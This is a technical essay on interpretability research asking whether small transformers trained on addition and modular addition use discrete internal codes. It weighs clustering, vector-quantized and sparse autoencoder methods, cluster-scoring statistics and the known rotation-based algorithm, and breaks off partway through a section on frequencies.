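# Do small transformers learn discrete internal vocabularies for arithmetic, or do their activations merely cluster?

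## What would it mean for a small transformer to have an internal vocabulary?

A transformer is a neural network that processes a sequence of symbols by passing vectors, which are lists of numbers, through a stack of layers. Large language models are transformers with billions of adjustable numbers, so researchers studying how transformers compute often train much smaller ones, with one to a few layers, from scratch on a single task such as addition. Every intermediate result in these small networks is a vector of real numbers. When researchers collect and sort the vectors, though, they often get a limited number of groups, and the groups often match familiar quantities such as carries or remainders. The network may have learned an internal vocabulary, a finite set of codes that it computes with. Or the vectors may merely lie close together, and the groups may result from the sorting procedure,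 the architecture or the task.

### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A transformer takes in tokens, which are items from a fixed list. Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, gave their addition network one token per digit, so "54321+77779=" is twelve tokens. The network first replaces each token with a vector called its embedding. The layers then modify these vectors, and an unembedding matrix turns the final vector at a position into a score, or logit, for every token that could come next.

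A layer usually has an attention block and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) block. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how they are connected by a vector at each position, called the residual stream. Each block takes its input from the stream and adds its output back, so at any depth the stream equals the embedding plus the outputs of all earlier blocks. Attention blocks move information between positions. Each contains several heads, and each head computes a weight for every available position, combines vectors from those positions using the weights, and adds the result to the stream. An MLP block works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple non-linear function (such as setting negative numbers to zero), and multiplies the result by another matrix.

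A hidden state, or activation, is the vector at one layer and one token position. Its individual numbers need not mean anything. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole residual stream, together with the matrices that interact with it, would not change the network's behavior. A code for "carry" therefore need not sit in any particular coordinate, so researchers look for it in how the vectors are arranged.

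### Two arithmetic tasks

Most of the evidence comes from two tasks. One is modular addition, which wraps round at a fixed number, as hours do on a clock, so 100 plus 50 is 37 modulo 113. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on inputs of the form "a b =" with this modulus. The model has a 128-dimensional residual stream, four attention heads and 512 MLP units. Nanda and colleagues trained it on 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible inputs and tested it on the rest. The network fitted its training examples early but did badly on the test inputs, then reached nearly 100% accuracy on them after about 10,000 passes through the training set. Researchers call this delayed generalization "grokking". The network had learned to treat numbers as points on circles and add them by rotation.

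*Shattered Compositionality* (2026) notes that digit-by-digit addition, the method taught in school, needs modular addition in each column together with carries. How a column handles carries depends only on its two digits. If they sum to 8 or less, as 45 of the 100 possible pairs do, the column never produces a carry. If they sum to 10 or more, as another 45 do, it always produces one. If they sum to exactly 9, as the remaining 10 do, it produces a carry only if it receives one from the right. A person working from right to left needs to remember only the carry, which is one bit. This is why *Rational Transductors* (2026) describes the task as a "full adder", a small machine with a carry bit as its memory.

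Quirke and Barez's transformer has to write the leftmost digit of the answer first, so it needs information about carries before it writes the columns that produce them. They trained a one-layer network on 1.8 million of the 10 billion possible five-digit questions. It had low loss on most questions but high loss when a carry had to pass through several columns, as in 445 + 555 = 1000. Later small transformers do better. *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (2024) reports 49 with near-perfect accuracy on addition and subtraction.

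Researchers like these tasks because they know a correct algorithm and can list every input. They can run the modular network on all 12,769 pairs. Running all 10 billion sums would be less practical, but they can easily generate every pattern of carries. They can also label each hidden state with the true value of any quantity that an algorithm might use, whereas ordinary text has no such labels. However, knowing a correct algorithm does not reveal which one the network uses, and few people would have guessed that a network would add using trigonometry.

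### Three claims about a group of hidden states

The statement that a network "has discrete states" can mean at least three things, and papers often run them together.

The geometric claim is that hidden states fall into groups whose members are closer to one another than to states in other groups. This claim is about distances, so one can check it without running the rest of the network.

The sufficiency claim is that the group label alone preserves the model's behaviour. To test it, a researcher replaces each hidden state with a single stand-in for its group, such as the group's average, and lets the remaining layers run. If the answers stay the same, they did not depend on whatever the stand-in left out.

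The computational claim is that later layers take the labels as input and combine them by rule, and that differences between states with the same label have no effect. Only this would amount to a vocabulary, because words are defined in the same way: all pronunciations of a word function alike in a language, and the word combines with others in regular ways.

Two simple cases show that some of these claims can be true while others are false. Suppose that, in the last layer of a network for addition modulo 113, the states at the equals sign form 113 tight groups according to the first number. The geometric claim is true, but the sufficiency claim is false, because replacing a state with its group's average erases the second number and the network can no longer answer. Now suppose the states sit at 113 points evenly spaced around a circle, one for each possible answer. Both claims are true,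 since the points are distinct and each determines the answer. Yet the output matrix may be computing the cosine of an angle, a formula that works for every angle on the circle. If so, the network does not need 113 separate symbols, and it would process a point halfway between two of the 113 in the same way.

Sufficiency is also easy to satisfy when there are many groups. If every input has its own group, the label identifies the input and therefore always preserves behaviour. A claim of sufficiency is informative only when there are far fewer groups than inputs and the labels still preserve behaviour on inputs that were not used to form the groups.

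*Markovian Circuit Tracing* (Abdullah X, 2026) makes similar distinctions in an experiment outside arithmetic. X trained small transformers on sequences from a process with four hidden states, and measured separately whether a probe could recover information about those states, whether clusters of activations followed the right transitions, and whether swapping activations changed the output. Success on one measure did not establish success on the others. In the easiest setting, a linear probe explained over 92% of the variance in the ideal predictor's beliefs about the hidden state, but the trained network had no reliable advantage over an untrained one.

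Philosophers have reached a similar position. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) proposes four conditions that together make an internal state a representation of something. The state must carry information about the thing, the system must be able to exploit that information, doing so must enable robust behaviour, and the state must play a part in the mechanism that produces the behaviour. Carrying information is the easiest condition to meet. A street map of Toronto carries information about the ink that the printer had in stock, but people navigating with the map don't use it to represent ink. Similarly, a cluster of activations can contain perfect information about the carried digits in a sum while the network computes its answer from something else.

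### Why finiteness proves nothing

A transformer normally produces the same hidden states for the same input. Addition modulo 113 has only 12,769 possible inputs, so there are at most 12,769 distinct hidden states at any given layer and position. This is true even of an untrained network with random weights, or one that gets every answer wrong. If each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, as in most language models, the hidden states at the first number's position depend only on that number, so there are at most 113 distinct states there at each layer.

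Finding a meaningful number of groups does not help much either. There are 113 possible answers, and each comes from 113 input pairs. Any network that solves the task must sort its inputs into those 113 sets by the time it produces an output, whether it uses a lookup table or rotates points on a circle. Similarly, a network that adds multi-digit numbers accurately must somehow account for carries. We should therefore expect groups that match the task's categories in any successful network, so finding them does not show which method the network uses.

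### Defining a state by its consequences

Under an older definition from computer science, two states are the same if and only if they produce the same outputs for all possible future inputs, regardless of the distance between them. In *Fool's Gold*, Kolen uses this definition to criticize early work on recurrent networks, which update one internal vector as they read. Kolen objects that methods that extract state machines by clustering ignore the definition.

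Take addition from right to left, for example. Neither 27 + 45 nor 31 + 52 leaves a carry, so adding the same further columns will give the same digits in both cases, and the two sums lead to the same state. After 68 + 47 a carry remains, so if the next column is 2 + 3, its digit will be 6 instead of 5. There are only these two states, however long the numbers are. A running total modulo 113 has 113 states, because two totals with different remainders will give different answers whatever number comes next.

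Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, turn this idea into two tests for sequence models. The first checks whether a model allows the same continuations after two sequences that lead to the same true state. The second checks whether, when two sequences lead to different states, the model identifies the continuations allowed in one state but not the other. Checking only the next token can be misleading. In one of their examples, players drop disks into seven columns that each hold 1,000. A model that picks columns at random, without tracking the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of states. They also trained transformers on directions from taxi rides in Manhattan. Nearly all the predicted turns were legal, but the street map implied by the models' longer routes included streets with impossible orientations. Both tests use only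 a model's outputs, so a model could pass them without having discrete internal codes.

The definition takes more care to apply to a transformer than to a recurrent network. A recurrent network carries everything forward in one vector, but later positions in a transformer can attend to many earlier vectors, so a single hidden state may be only part of what determines the output. In the two-number modular task, only an equals sign follows the second number, so "the same under every continuation" means only "gives the same answer" at that point, which is a weak requirement. A more useful test is to place each of two hidden states at the same point in the network and check whether they lead to the same outputs whatever the rest of the computation contains. Requiring every logit to be exactly equal is too strict in practice, so researchers have to choose how much difference to tolerate.

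An interchange intervention does this directly by inserting part of the hidden state from one input into the network's run on another. If a state from a sum with a carry goes into a sum without one, the next digit should rise by one, with 9 becoming 0. This should happen whichever carrying sum supplied the state, because a code for "carry" holds no further detail. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) provides a formal theory of when a simple algorithm faithfully describes a network. In the version given in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), a map translates hidden states into the algorithm's states. The map must reach every state of the algorithm, and interventions on the algorithm must have the same effects as the corresponding interventions on the network.

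### Rival explanations

A learned vocabulary is one explanation for hidden states that sort neatly into groups. Quirke and Barez propose something close to it. They argue that, to produce a middle digit of the answer, one attention head supplies the last digit of that column's sum, which has ten possible values. Another supplies whether the next column to the right carries, sums to nine or does neither. A third supplies whether the column beyond that carries. The MLP then maps each of the 10 × 3 × 2 = 60 combinations to a digit, though they say they have not proven this step experimentally. In *States Hidden in Hidden States*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024) hypothesize that large language models adding as many as 15 numbers at once form implicit discrete states and calculate with them symbolically. They also found that the states lose a good deal of information, which contributes to wrong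 answers.

In a plot, a continuous representation sampled at finitely many points would look much like a discrete vocabulary. For example, a network may compute with angles that could take any value, but show only 113 of them because the task has only 113 numbers. Even a process with finitely many hidden states can call for a continuous representation. *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) reports that the activations of transformers trained on such a process form a fractal pattern that matches the probabilities an ideal predictor would assign to the hidden states. Gradually pushing an activation from one group towards another should help distinguish the two explanations. If the network uses a vocabulary, the push should have little effect at first and then switch the output. The network's scores should instead change steadily all the way if the representation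 is continuous, although the most likely answer will still jump at some point.

The groups may also come from the method or the architecture. K-means, a common clustering method, returns as many groups as the researcher requests, whatever the data look like. In X's easiest setting, clusters from an untrained transformer recovered the process's transitions almost as well as clusters from a trained one. The error was 0.120 for the untrained model and 0.114 for the trained one, compared with 0.379 for shuffled labels. In a harder setting, however, training clearly improved the results, so researchers have to test this explanation case by case.

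A network could also use symbols but add several of them together in one vector, which a search for clusters would miss. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) describe each symbol as a filler bound to a role. For example, the digit 3 might be bound to the role "numerator". Multiplying a filler vector *f* by a role vector *r* gives a table of numbers, and the hidden state is the sum of these tables after a linear transformation: *W*(Σ *f*ᵢ ⊗ *r*ᵢ) + *b*. A state that holds three digits this way has 1,000 possible values, and sorting them into ten groups may not recover any of the digits.

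McCoy and colleagues tested the idea on GPT-OSS, a large language model, using problems such as 7 + −6 × 3. Replacing the model's hidden states for the input with sums of this form lowered its accuracy by less than 2.4 percentage points. Editing one number within the sum changed the answer as predicted about 98% of the time. But arithmetic was the only one of six tasks in which their formula did not clearly extend to pairings of filler and role that it had not been fitted on. GPT-OSS may therefore store "3 in the first position" as a single unit in arithmetic, though it is still true in general that clusters are neither necessary nor sufficient for symbols.

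A network might also combine these schemes, with a continuous code in one layer and something closer to a table in the next. The scheme it uses affects how a researcher can read or edit the computation. If the network has a vocabulary, a researcher can list all its codes and rules, and can change a carry by swapping one code for another. If it computes with angles, the same list would cover only the cases already seen, not those between them, and the right edit would be a rotation. McCoy and colleagues argue that an analysis that starts from the wrong units is bound to fail. A researcher who mistakes an accidental cluster for a carry may swap it for another and find that the sum doesn't change.

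## How do researchers turn hidden states into codes, and why does this nearly always succeed?

Researchers usually look for a vocabulary in a trained network. They run the network on many inputs, record the hidden state at one layer and position, and fit a codebook to the recorded vectors. This leaves the network unchanged, unlike training it to compute through codes from the start. The common methods are k-means, vector-quantized autoencoders and sparse autoencoders. They all look for codes that reproduce the hidden states with little error, and with enough codes they usually succeed, whether or not the network has a vocabulary.

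### K-means

K-means replaces each hidden state with one of *k* vectors called centroids. The researcher chooses *k*, and the method looks for regions *R*ᵢ and centroids *ν*ᵢ that minimize

Σᵢ Σₓ ‖*x* − *ν*ᵢ‖²,

where the inner sum runs over the states *x* in region *R*ᵢ. This is the total squared distance between the states and their centroids. The usual algorithm starts with *k* guesses and alternates between two steps. The assignment step puts each state in the region of its nearest centroid, and the update step moves each centroid to the average of the states in its region. Neither step can increase the total, so the algorithm eventually settles, though not always on the best solution.

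If k-means starts with the numbers 1 to 6, *k* = 2 and centroids at 1 and 6, the assignment step puts 1, 2 and 3 in one group and 4, 5 and 6 in the other. The update step moves the centroids to 2 and 5, after which nothing changes. The total squared distance is 4, compared with 17.5 for a single centroid at 3.5, so two codes account for 77% of the variance. But 3 is as close to 4 as it is to 2, so the data have no natural boundary between the two groups.

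Adding centroids reduces the error further, until it reaches zero when every distinct state has its own centroid. Many researchers plot the error against *k* and look for an "elbow" where the curve flattens, a rule that Tibshirani and Walther attribute to statistical folklore in *Cluster Validation by Prediction Strength* (2005).

### Vector-quantized autoencoders

An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input from a restricted representation. Van den Oord, Vinyals and Kavukcuoglu (2017) introduced a version in *Neural Discrete Representation Learning* that uses a codebook, a set of vectors called codes, as the restriction. An encoder turns the input *x* into a vector *z*(*x*), the nearest code *e* replaces that vector, and a decoder learns to rebuild the input from *e* alone. They used it for images, video and speech. To study a transformer, researchers feed in its hidden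 states instead.

Networks learn from gradients, which measure how the error would change if each number changed slightly. A slight change in *z*(*x*) usually leaves the nearest code the same, so the lookup step provides no useful gradient. Van den Oord and colleagues get round this with a "straight-through" estimate. They take the gradient at the decoder's input and copy it to the encoder's output, as though there had been no lookup. The codes themselves then get no gradient from the reconstruction error, so the full training objective has two more terms:

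reconstruction error + ‖sg[*z*(*x*)] − *e*‖² + *β*‖*z*(*x*) − sg[*e*]‖²

Here sg means "treat this as a constant". The middle term pulls the code towards the encoder's output, much like the update step in k-means. The last term, called the commitment loss, pulls the encoder's output towards the code. Van den Oord and colleagues set *β* to 0.25 and found that values from 0.1 to 2 gave similar results. Because of the commitment loss, the encoder's outputs tend to bunch around the codes even if the original hidden states did not. Tight clusters in the encoder's space are therefore poor evidence that the transformer's own hidden states are clustered.

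Many codes may also end up unused, a problem known as codebook collapse. Lu, Koyun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Stationarity*, trace it to the encoder changing during training. A code moves only when an input selects it, so if the encoder's outputs drift away from a code, it stays where it is and may never be used again. Their remedies either move unselected codes too, by an amount that shrinks with distance, or pass the whole codebook through a small transformer so that each update shifts every code. Both led to nearly full use of the codebook on images of faces. According to *A Unified Rate-Distortion Perspective on Vector, Product, and Scalar Quantization* (2026), collapse can be especially pronounced in large codebooks. *Distributional Matching for Vector Quantization* (2026) adds that a codebook has effectively collapsed if one code takes nearly all the inputs, even when every code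 is used.

This makes it risky to infer the number of symbols from the number of codes in use. If a researcher provides 512 codes and finds only 20 in use, the transformer may have 20 symbols, or the other codes may have fallen out of use early in training. The remedies can inflate the count by spreading codes over states that could be described with fewer.

Yu, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts*, fitted such a codebook to the hidden states of larger language models. They started the codes far apart and moved any code that went unused for too long to a badly reconstructed state. To test the codes, they removed the direction of the assigned code's average from the state that drives the model's prediction, and measured how much the model's confidence changed. For Llama-2-7B on a test of toxic comments, the change was 0.123, compared with 0.050 for k-means and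 0.080 for hierarchical clustering, which repeatedly merges similar groups. For the smaller model RoBERTa, k-means did slightly better, at 0.483 against 0.466. The models evidently use information along these directions, but states can vary continuously along a direction, so the test does not show that the models treat all states with the same code alike.

### Sparse autoencoders

K-means gives each state a single code. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead describes it as a sum of a few features, each with its own strength:

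*z* = *ρ*(*W*ₑ*x* + *b*ₑ), *x̂* = *W*_d *z* + *b*_d

The vector *z* has one entry per feature and may be much longer than *x*, but the function *ρ* sets most entries to zero. In the TopK version, *ρ* keeps only the *K* largest. The decoder adds up the columns of *W*_d that belong to the active features. Training minimizes the squared difference between *x* and *x̂*. Versions that do not fix the number of active features usually add a penalty for activity. This method suits states that combine several symbols. A state that holds three digits would need 1,000 k-means codes, but 30 features might be enough, one for each digit in each place.

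In *SplInterp*, Budd, Ideami and colleagues (2025) show that SAEs generalize k-means. If the space of hidden states is divided into regions, and the encoder outputs a 1 for the region that contains *x* and a 0 for every other region, then the decoder returns that region's column and the reconstruction error is exactly the k-means objective. Real SAEs are more flexible because their features have strengths, which lets the reconstruction vary linearly within a region. Each region also corresponds to a combination of features, so there can be far more regions than features. A TopK SAE with 100 features, three of them active at a time, has up to 161,700 regions.

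Budd and colleagues also prove that SAEs are less accurate than the best method that uses a separate linear formula in each region. That method sorts states into regions much as k-means does, then fits the main directions of variation within each region. On 100 points from three clusters in a plane, the SAE's error fell between those of k-means and k-means with one such direction per cluster. An SAE can, however, use the same feature in many regions, which makes the feature easier to interpret. Like k-means, it can still divide up a continuous shape.

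### Sixteen codes for a circle

Suppose a network stores a number as an angle, so that its hidden states lie evenly around a circle of radius 1. There are no clusters, because every stretch of the circle looks like every other. Cut the circle into *K* equal arcs anyway, and give each arc one code at the average of its points. The average lies slightly inside the circle because the arc is curved. Its distance from the centre is the average of cos *θ* over angles from −π/*K* to π/*K*:

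*r* = (*K*/2π) ∫ cos *θ* d*θ* = sin(π/*K*) / (π/*K*)

For any group of points, the mean squared distance from their average is their mean squared length minus the squared length of the average. Every point on this circle has length 1, so the mean squared error is

1 − *r*² = 1 − (sin(π/*K*) / (π/*K*))².

The error is about 0.19 with 4 codes, 0.05 with 8 and 0.013 with 16, compared with 1 for a single code at the centre. So 16 codes, which take 4 bits, capture almost 99% of the variance. *Uniform distributions on curves and quantization* (2018) proves that no other set of *K* codes has a smaller error. The best k-means solution would therefore be these arcs, but the cuts could start anywhere, since rotating them all together doesn't change the error.

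The error soon falls in proportion to 1/*K*². *Conditional Optimal Sets and the Quantization Coefficients for Some Uniform Distributions* (2024) shows that it approaches π²/(3*K*²), so doubling the number of codes cuts it to about a quarter. The error falls more slowly in more dimensions. A scaling argument in *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) implies that, for evenly spread data, it falls roughly as *K* to the power −2/*d*, where *d* is the number of dimensions. With ten dimensions, halving the error takes about 32 times as many codes. A small codebook will therefore fail on some continuous data. But if a network trained on one narrow task has states that vary in only a few ways, a small codebook can reproduce them well even if they contain no discrete symbols.

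Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained SAEs on points from such a circle, which is a simple manifold (a smooth shape such as a curve or surface). They found that SAEs could "tile" the circle, with each feature responding to one part of it. This happened with 4, 8 and 24 features, and the loss kept falling as they added features, up to several dozen. A researcher who did not know about the circle might have reported the 24 features as separate concepts.

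Michaud and colleagues were mainly concerned that an SAE might use its features for tiling and miss rarer concepts. In one simulation, a single continuous feature took up most of the capacity, so an SAE with 100 million features found only 3 million distinct ones. But the effect depends on the shape. When the points also varied in their distance from the centre, between 0.5 and 2, the SAEs did not tile, and extra features soon stopped helping. The researchers leave open whether SAEs tile this wastefully on real networks.

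Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, studied this in Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. In their terms, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) captures a manifold if the same small group of features can reconstruct all of it, and shatters it if separate features cover separate parts. They mostly found an intermediate case they call dilution, where many overlapping features respond to different parts of the manifold and no small group can reconstruct all of it. The SAEs they analysed all explained more than 85% of the variance in the hidden states, so a good reconstruction did not guarantee that the manifold's shape would be recognizable in the features.

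Some SAE features look very much like symbols. For days of the week, features specialized in particular days. For calendar years, most SAEs had features that followed the last digit, becoming active every ten years, and others that carried information about the decade. But when Bhalla and colleagues moved the model's hidden state gradually from the average for Wednesday to the average for Thursday, its output probabilities also changed smoothly, which fits a continuous representation better than seven separate codes.

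The number of pieces an SAE finds can also depend on its settings. Bhalla and colleagues built artificial data from 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and spirals, and kept the data fixed while varying how many features could be active at once. With very few, the SAEs scattered each shape across unrelated features. They captured the shapes best with about four, and with more they spread each shape over redundant features.

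### Matching clusters to carries

After finding clusters, researchers usually compare them with a quantity that an algorithm would need. The simplest score is purity. The textbook section *Evaluation of clustering* defines it as

purity = (1/*N*) Σₖ maxⱼ |*ω*ₖ ∩ *c*ⱼ|,

where the *ω*ₖ are the clusters and the *c*ⱼ are the true classes. In words, label each cluster with its most common class, and count the share of items whose class matches the label. A purity of 1 means that no cluster mixes classes.

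If no carry comes in from the right, 55 of the 100 digit pairs produce no carry, so putting all 100 in one cluster labelled "no carry" gives a purity of 55%. Giving each pair its own cluster gives 100%. Ten clusters based only on the first digit reach 75%, even though they contain no information about the second digit. This is because the first digit often makes one outcome more likely. When it is 9, nine of the ten possible second digits produce a carry, and when it is 1, only one does.

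Mutual information, which measures how much knowing the cluster reduces uncertainty about the class, has the same flaw, since it never falls when clusters are split. *Evaluation of clustering* recommends dividing it by the average of the cluster entropy and the class entropy. Entropy measures how uncertain an item's group is, and it grows as clusters multiply. The result, normalized mutual information, penalizes large codebooks, but 100 single-pair clusters still score 0.26.

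A correction for chance deals with this more directly. The Rand index looks at every pair of items and counts how often two groupings agree on whether the items belong together. Its adjusted version compares this agreement with the level expected if someone shuffled the items at random while keeping the group sizes fixed:

adjusted score = (observed − expected) / (maximum − expected)

A perfect match scores 1, and random agreement scores 0 on average. Clusters of one item each also score 0, because shuffling them changes nothing. Adjusted mutual information corrects mutual information for chance in the same way. The scores for the carry example are as follows.

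| Grouping of the 100 digit pairs | Clusters | Purity | Normalized mutual information | Adjusted Rand index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All together | 1 | 55% | 0 | 0 |
| By first digit | 10 | 75% | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| By exact sum of the digits | 19 | 100% | 0.40 | 0.12 |
| One cluster per pair | 100 | 100% | 0.26 | 0 |
| By carry | 2 | 100% | 1 | 1 |

The row for exact sums shows a drawback of the correction. A network with one code for each of the 19 possible sums would have a good vocabulary for addition, and each code would determine the carry. But its adjusted Rand index against carry labels is only 0.12, because it separates many pairs that the labels group together. A low score may therefore mean only that the researcher picked the wrong labels. If the researcher tries many sets of labels and reports only the best match, a high score may be due to luck.

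### Testing clusters on new data

Researchers can also fit the codes on some hidden states and test them on others. But a test that measures only reconstruction error will not reveal the circle, because new points on the circle fall into the same arcs as the old ones and the codes reconstruct them just as well.

Tibshirani and Walther propose a more demanding test called prediction strength. It splits the data in two and clusters each half separately. For each cluster in the test half, it finds the share of pairs of points that the centroids from the training half would also put together. The prediction strength is the lowest share for any cluster, averaged over several random splits. They suggest choosing the largest number of clusters, *k*, with a prediction strength above 0.8 or 0.9. Data with two well-separated clusters passes easily with *k* = 2, but with *k* = 3 the extra boundary tends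 to fall in a different place in each half.

On the circle, none of the boundaries is necessary. If the arcs from the two halves are offset by a fraction *f* of an arc, the training centroids split each test arc into parts of size *f* and 1 − *f*, and a pair of points from that arc stays together with probability *f*² + (1 − *f*)². Averaged over all offsets, this is 2/3, which is below the 0.8 threshold. A single split would pass by luck about 23% of the time, so it matters that the score is averaged over splits.

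A good result on held-out data may not carry over to data of a different kind. In an informal experiment posted on an online forum, one researcher fitted a vector-quantized autoencoder to GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model. The model was completing sentences that mention two people, one of whom gives something away, so that the next word should be the other person's name. The researcher assigned one code to the residual stream at each stage, from the embedding to the last layer, giving 13 codes per run. A decision tree, which classifies by applying a series of simple tests, then used the codes to distinguish these sentences from others. It reached 93% accuracy on held-out sentences with a depth of only two tests. A version that could test for individual codes reached 100% with a depth of six.

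The codes contain less than these scores suggest. Decoding the most informative one produced a list of names, so it probably meant little more than "a name comes next". The researcher then made the task harder by using comparison sentences that also required care with names, and cut the codebook to 32 codes. Accuracy fell to 89%, but the most informative code now came from an attention block that earlier research had linked to suppressing the repeated name. Swapping activations between sentences confirmed that this block made the largest positive contribution to the answer. But the researcher had not yet isolated the effect of the code itself, so the swaps do not show that the model uses the code as a symbol.

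A commenter objected that the training and test sentences were so similar that 100% accuracy showed little, and asked for a simple baseline and an out-of-distribution test. The researcher replied that the autoencoder had learned its codes without labels, and that similar errors on the training and test sets ruled out overfitting. The commenter conceded that this might not technically be overfitting, but pointed out that comparing those errors did not measure generalization. I think the objection is right and also applies to arithmetic.

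 Random five-digit sums rarely carry through four columns in a row, so codes that work on random held-out sums could still fail on those.

### Comparing with unclustered data

The gap statistic, introduced by Tibshirani, Walther and Hastie (2001), in *Estimating the number of clusters in a data set*, asks whether clustering reduces the error more than it would on data without clusters. The researcher generates random reference data, clusters them in the same way, and computes

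Gap(*k*) = E[log *W*′(*k*)] − log *W*(*k*),

where *W*(*k*) is the within-cluster error on the real data, *W*′(*k*) is the error on the reference data, and E denotes the average over many reference sets. The rule picks the smallest *k* beyond which another cluster brings no clear improvement in the gap. The reference data usually fill a box around the real data evenly, with sides along either the original axes or the main directions of variation.

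For a circle of radius 1, both choices give a filled square with sides of length 2. This is a poor comparison, because the square is two-dimensional and the circle is a one-dimensional curve. With 4 codes, the mean squared error is about 0.17 for the square and 0.19 for the circle. With 16 codes, it is about 0.04 for the square but only 0.013 for the circle. The gap keeps growing as the researcher adds codes, which shows that the states are not spread evenly through the square. Many small clusters might produce the same pattern, but a continuous curve is enough to explain it. A better reference for an arithmetic network would be points spread evenly along whatever curve its states seem to follow.

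The statistic has also given wrong results on simpler data. *Stop using the elbow criterion for k-means* (2022) found that it worked fairly well on artificial clusters but failed to identify uniform data as unclustered. *A comparison of Gap statistic definitions with and without logarithm function* (2011) cites an earlier report that the statistic tends to overestimate the number of clusters, and argues that taking the logarithm can make the estimates worse.

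### Kolen's objections

The tests so far concern how hidden states are arranged, but a vocabulary also needs rules for what happens next. In 1993 Kolen gave two arguments that state machines extracted by clustering can have the wrong rules.

One argument is that nearby states can have very different futures. Kolen took a small recurrent network with three state units, whose output was A or B depending on the sign of one unit. A thousand starting points within a ball of radius 0.01 gave the same output at first. By the seventh step they lay on both sides of the boundary between A and B, and by the fiftieth they had spread over the full range of states that the network visits. Any reasonable clustering would have given the thousand starting points one code, so the extracted machine would seem to move from that code to different states at random, even though the network is deterministic. Smaller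 clusters only delay the problem, because the distance between points grows exponentially until they have spread out.

Kolen grants that clustering works for feed-forward networks, in which information passes through a fixed series of layers, because each layer keeps neighbouring points together. This covers a small transformer making a single prediction. The reason needs some qualification, since an MLP that sets negative numbers to zero can merge distinct points, and a layer can also stretch small differences. But a network with one or two layers can stretch them only once or twice, whereas a recurrent network can do so at every step. A transformer that writes an answer digit by digit does feed its output back in, but as whole tokens, which discard differences too small to change the digit.

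Kolen's other argument uses a point that moves round a circle at constant speed, and it does not depend on small differences growing. An observer checks the point's position at regular intervals and writes "l" if it is in the left half of the circle or "r" if it is in the right half. The record consists of runs such as rrrlll or rrrllll, in which the numbers of r's and l's differ by at most one. The runs from many points moving at different speeds together form a context-free language, a class that also includes the language of correctly nested brackets. Recognizing the language of these runs requires a memory with no fixed limit, because the runs can be of any length.

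If the observer instead divides the circle into three regions, "l", "c" and "r", the runs look like rrrccclll, with the three counts again differing by at most one. These runs form a context-sensitive language, which no context-free grammar can describe. Only the observer's boundaries have changed, and the points move exactly as before, so the apparent complexity of the process cannot be a property of the motion itself.

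The choice of boundaries matters just as much for a network that adds by rotating points on a circle. For addition modulo 112, dividing the circle into 16 arcs of seven numbers each gives codes that capture almost 99% of the variance. But if one number is in arc 3 and the other is in arc 5, counting from zero, their sum may be in arc 8 or arc 9, depending on where the two numbers lie within their arcs. Of the 49 combinations, 28 lead to arc 8 and 21 to arc 9, so a rule that uses only the codes can be right at most 57% of the time. The missing information is in effect a carry from one arc to the next. The network still has it, in the small differences within each arc that count as error in the codebook.

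## What do small transformers compute with when they add modulo a number?

The small transformers that researchers have analyzed mostly do modular addition by computing with angles, which can take any value. They do this even though the task looks well suited to an internal vocabulary, with fixed lists of inputs and answers and one rule connecting them. Better candidates for discrete codes come from two related tasks, multiplying permutations and doing algebra with symbols whose meanings keep changing.

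### Adding by rotation

Nanda and colleagues worked out the following algorithm from the weights and activations of their one-layer transformer, which adds modulo 113.

The embedding maps each number *a* to the point (cos(*wa*), sin(*wa*)), which lies on a circle at the angle *wa*. Here *w* = 2π*k*/113, and the whole number *k* is the frequency, or how many times the numbers from 0 to 112 go round the circle. The network uses several frequencies, so each number has a point on each of several circles.

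The attention and MLP blocks then combine the points for *a* and *b* into the point at the angle *w*(*a* + *b*), using two identities from trigonometry:

cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*) cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

The products are the hard part because a linear layer can only add its inputs. Attention can multiply inputs together, since the weights it applies to vectors depend on the input.

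Finally, the output matrices give each candidate answer *c* the score cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which is highest when *c* matches the sum. By a similar identity, this score equals cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) cos(*wc*) + sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) sin(*wc*). For each *c*, cos(*wc*) and sin(*wc*) are fixed numbers, so the network can store them as weights and doesn't need to multiply activations again.

For 7 + 8 modulo 12 with a single frequency of 1, each step is 30°, as on a clock face, so 7 is at 210° and 8 is at 240°. Their coordinates are (−0.87, −0.5) and (−0.5, −0.87). The first identity gives 0.43 − 0.43 = 0 and the second gives 0.25 + 0.75 = 1. The resulting point, (0, 1), is at 90°, which is 210° + 240° = 450° minus a full turn, and is the position of 3, the correct answer. The score for 3 is cos 0° = 1, while 2 and 4 each score cos 30° = 0.87, and 9, on the opposite side, scores −1.

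With 113 numbers on one circle, neighbours are only 3.2° apart, so the nearest wrong answers would score 0.998, almost as high as the right answer's 1. Using several frequencies widens this gap, because numbers that are close together on one circle are usually far apart on another. Nanda and colleagues' network relied on frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and no wrong answer scores more than about 2.6.

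### Removing frequencies

Any function of 113 numbers is a sum of waves at up to 56 frequencies plus a constant, so finding waves in a network is evidence only if the network needs few of those frequencies. If every number had its own unrelated vector, as separate symbols might, the embedding would spread over all 56. Only six frequencies had a noticeable size in the embedding, and later parts of the network made significant use of only five.

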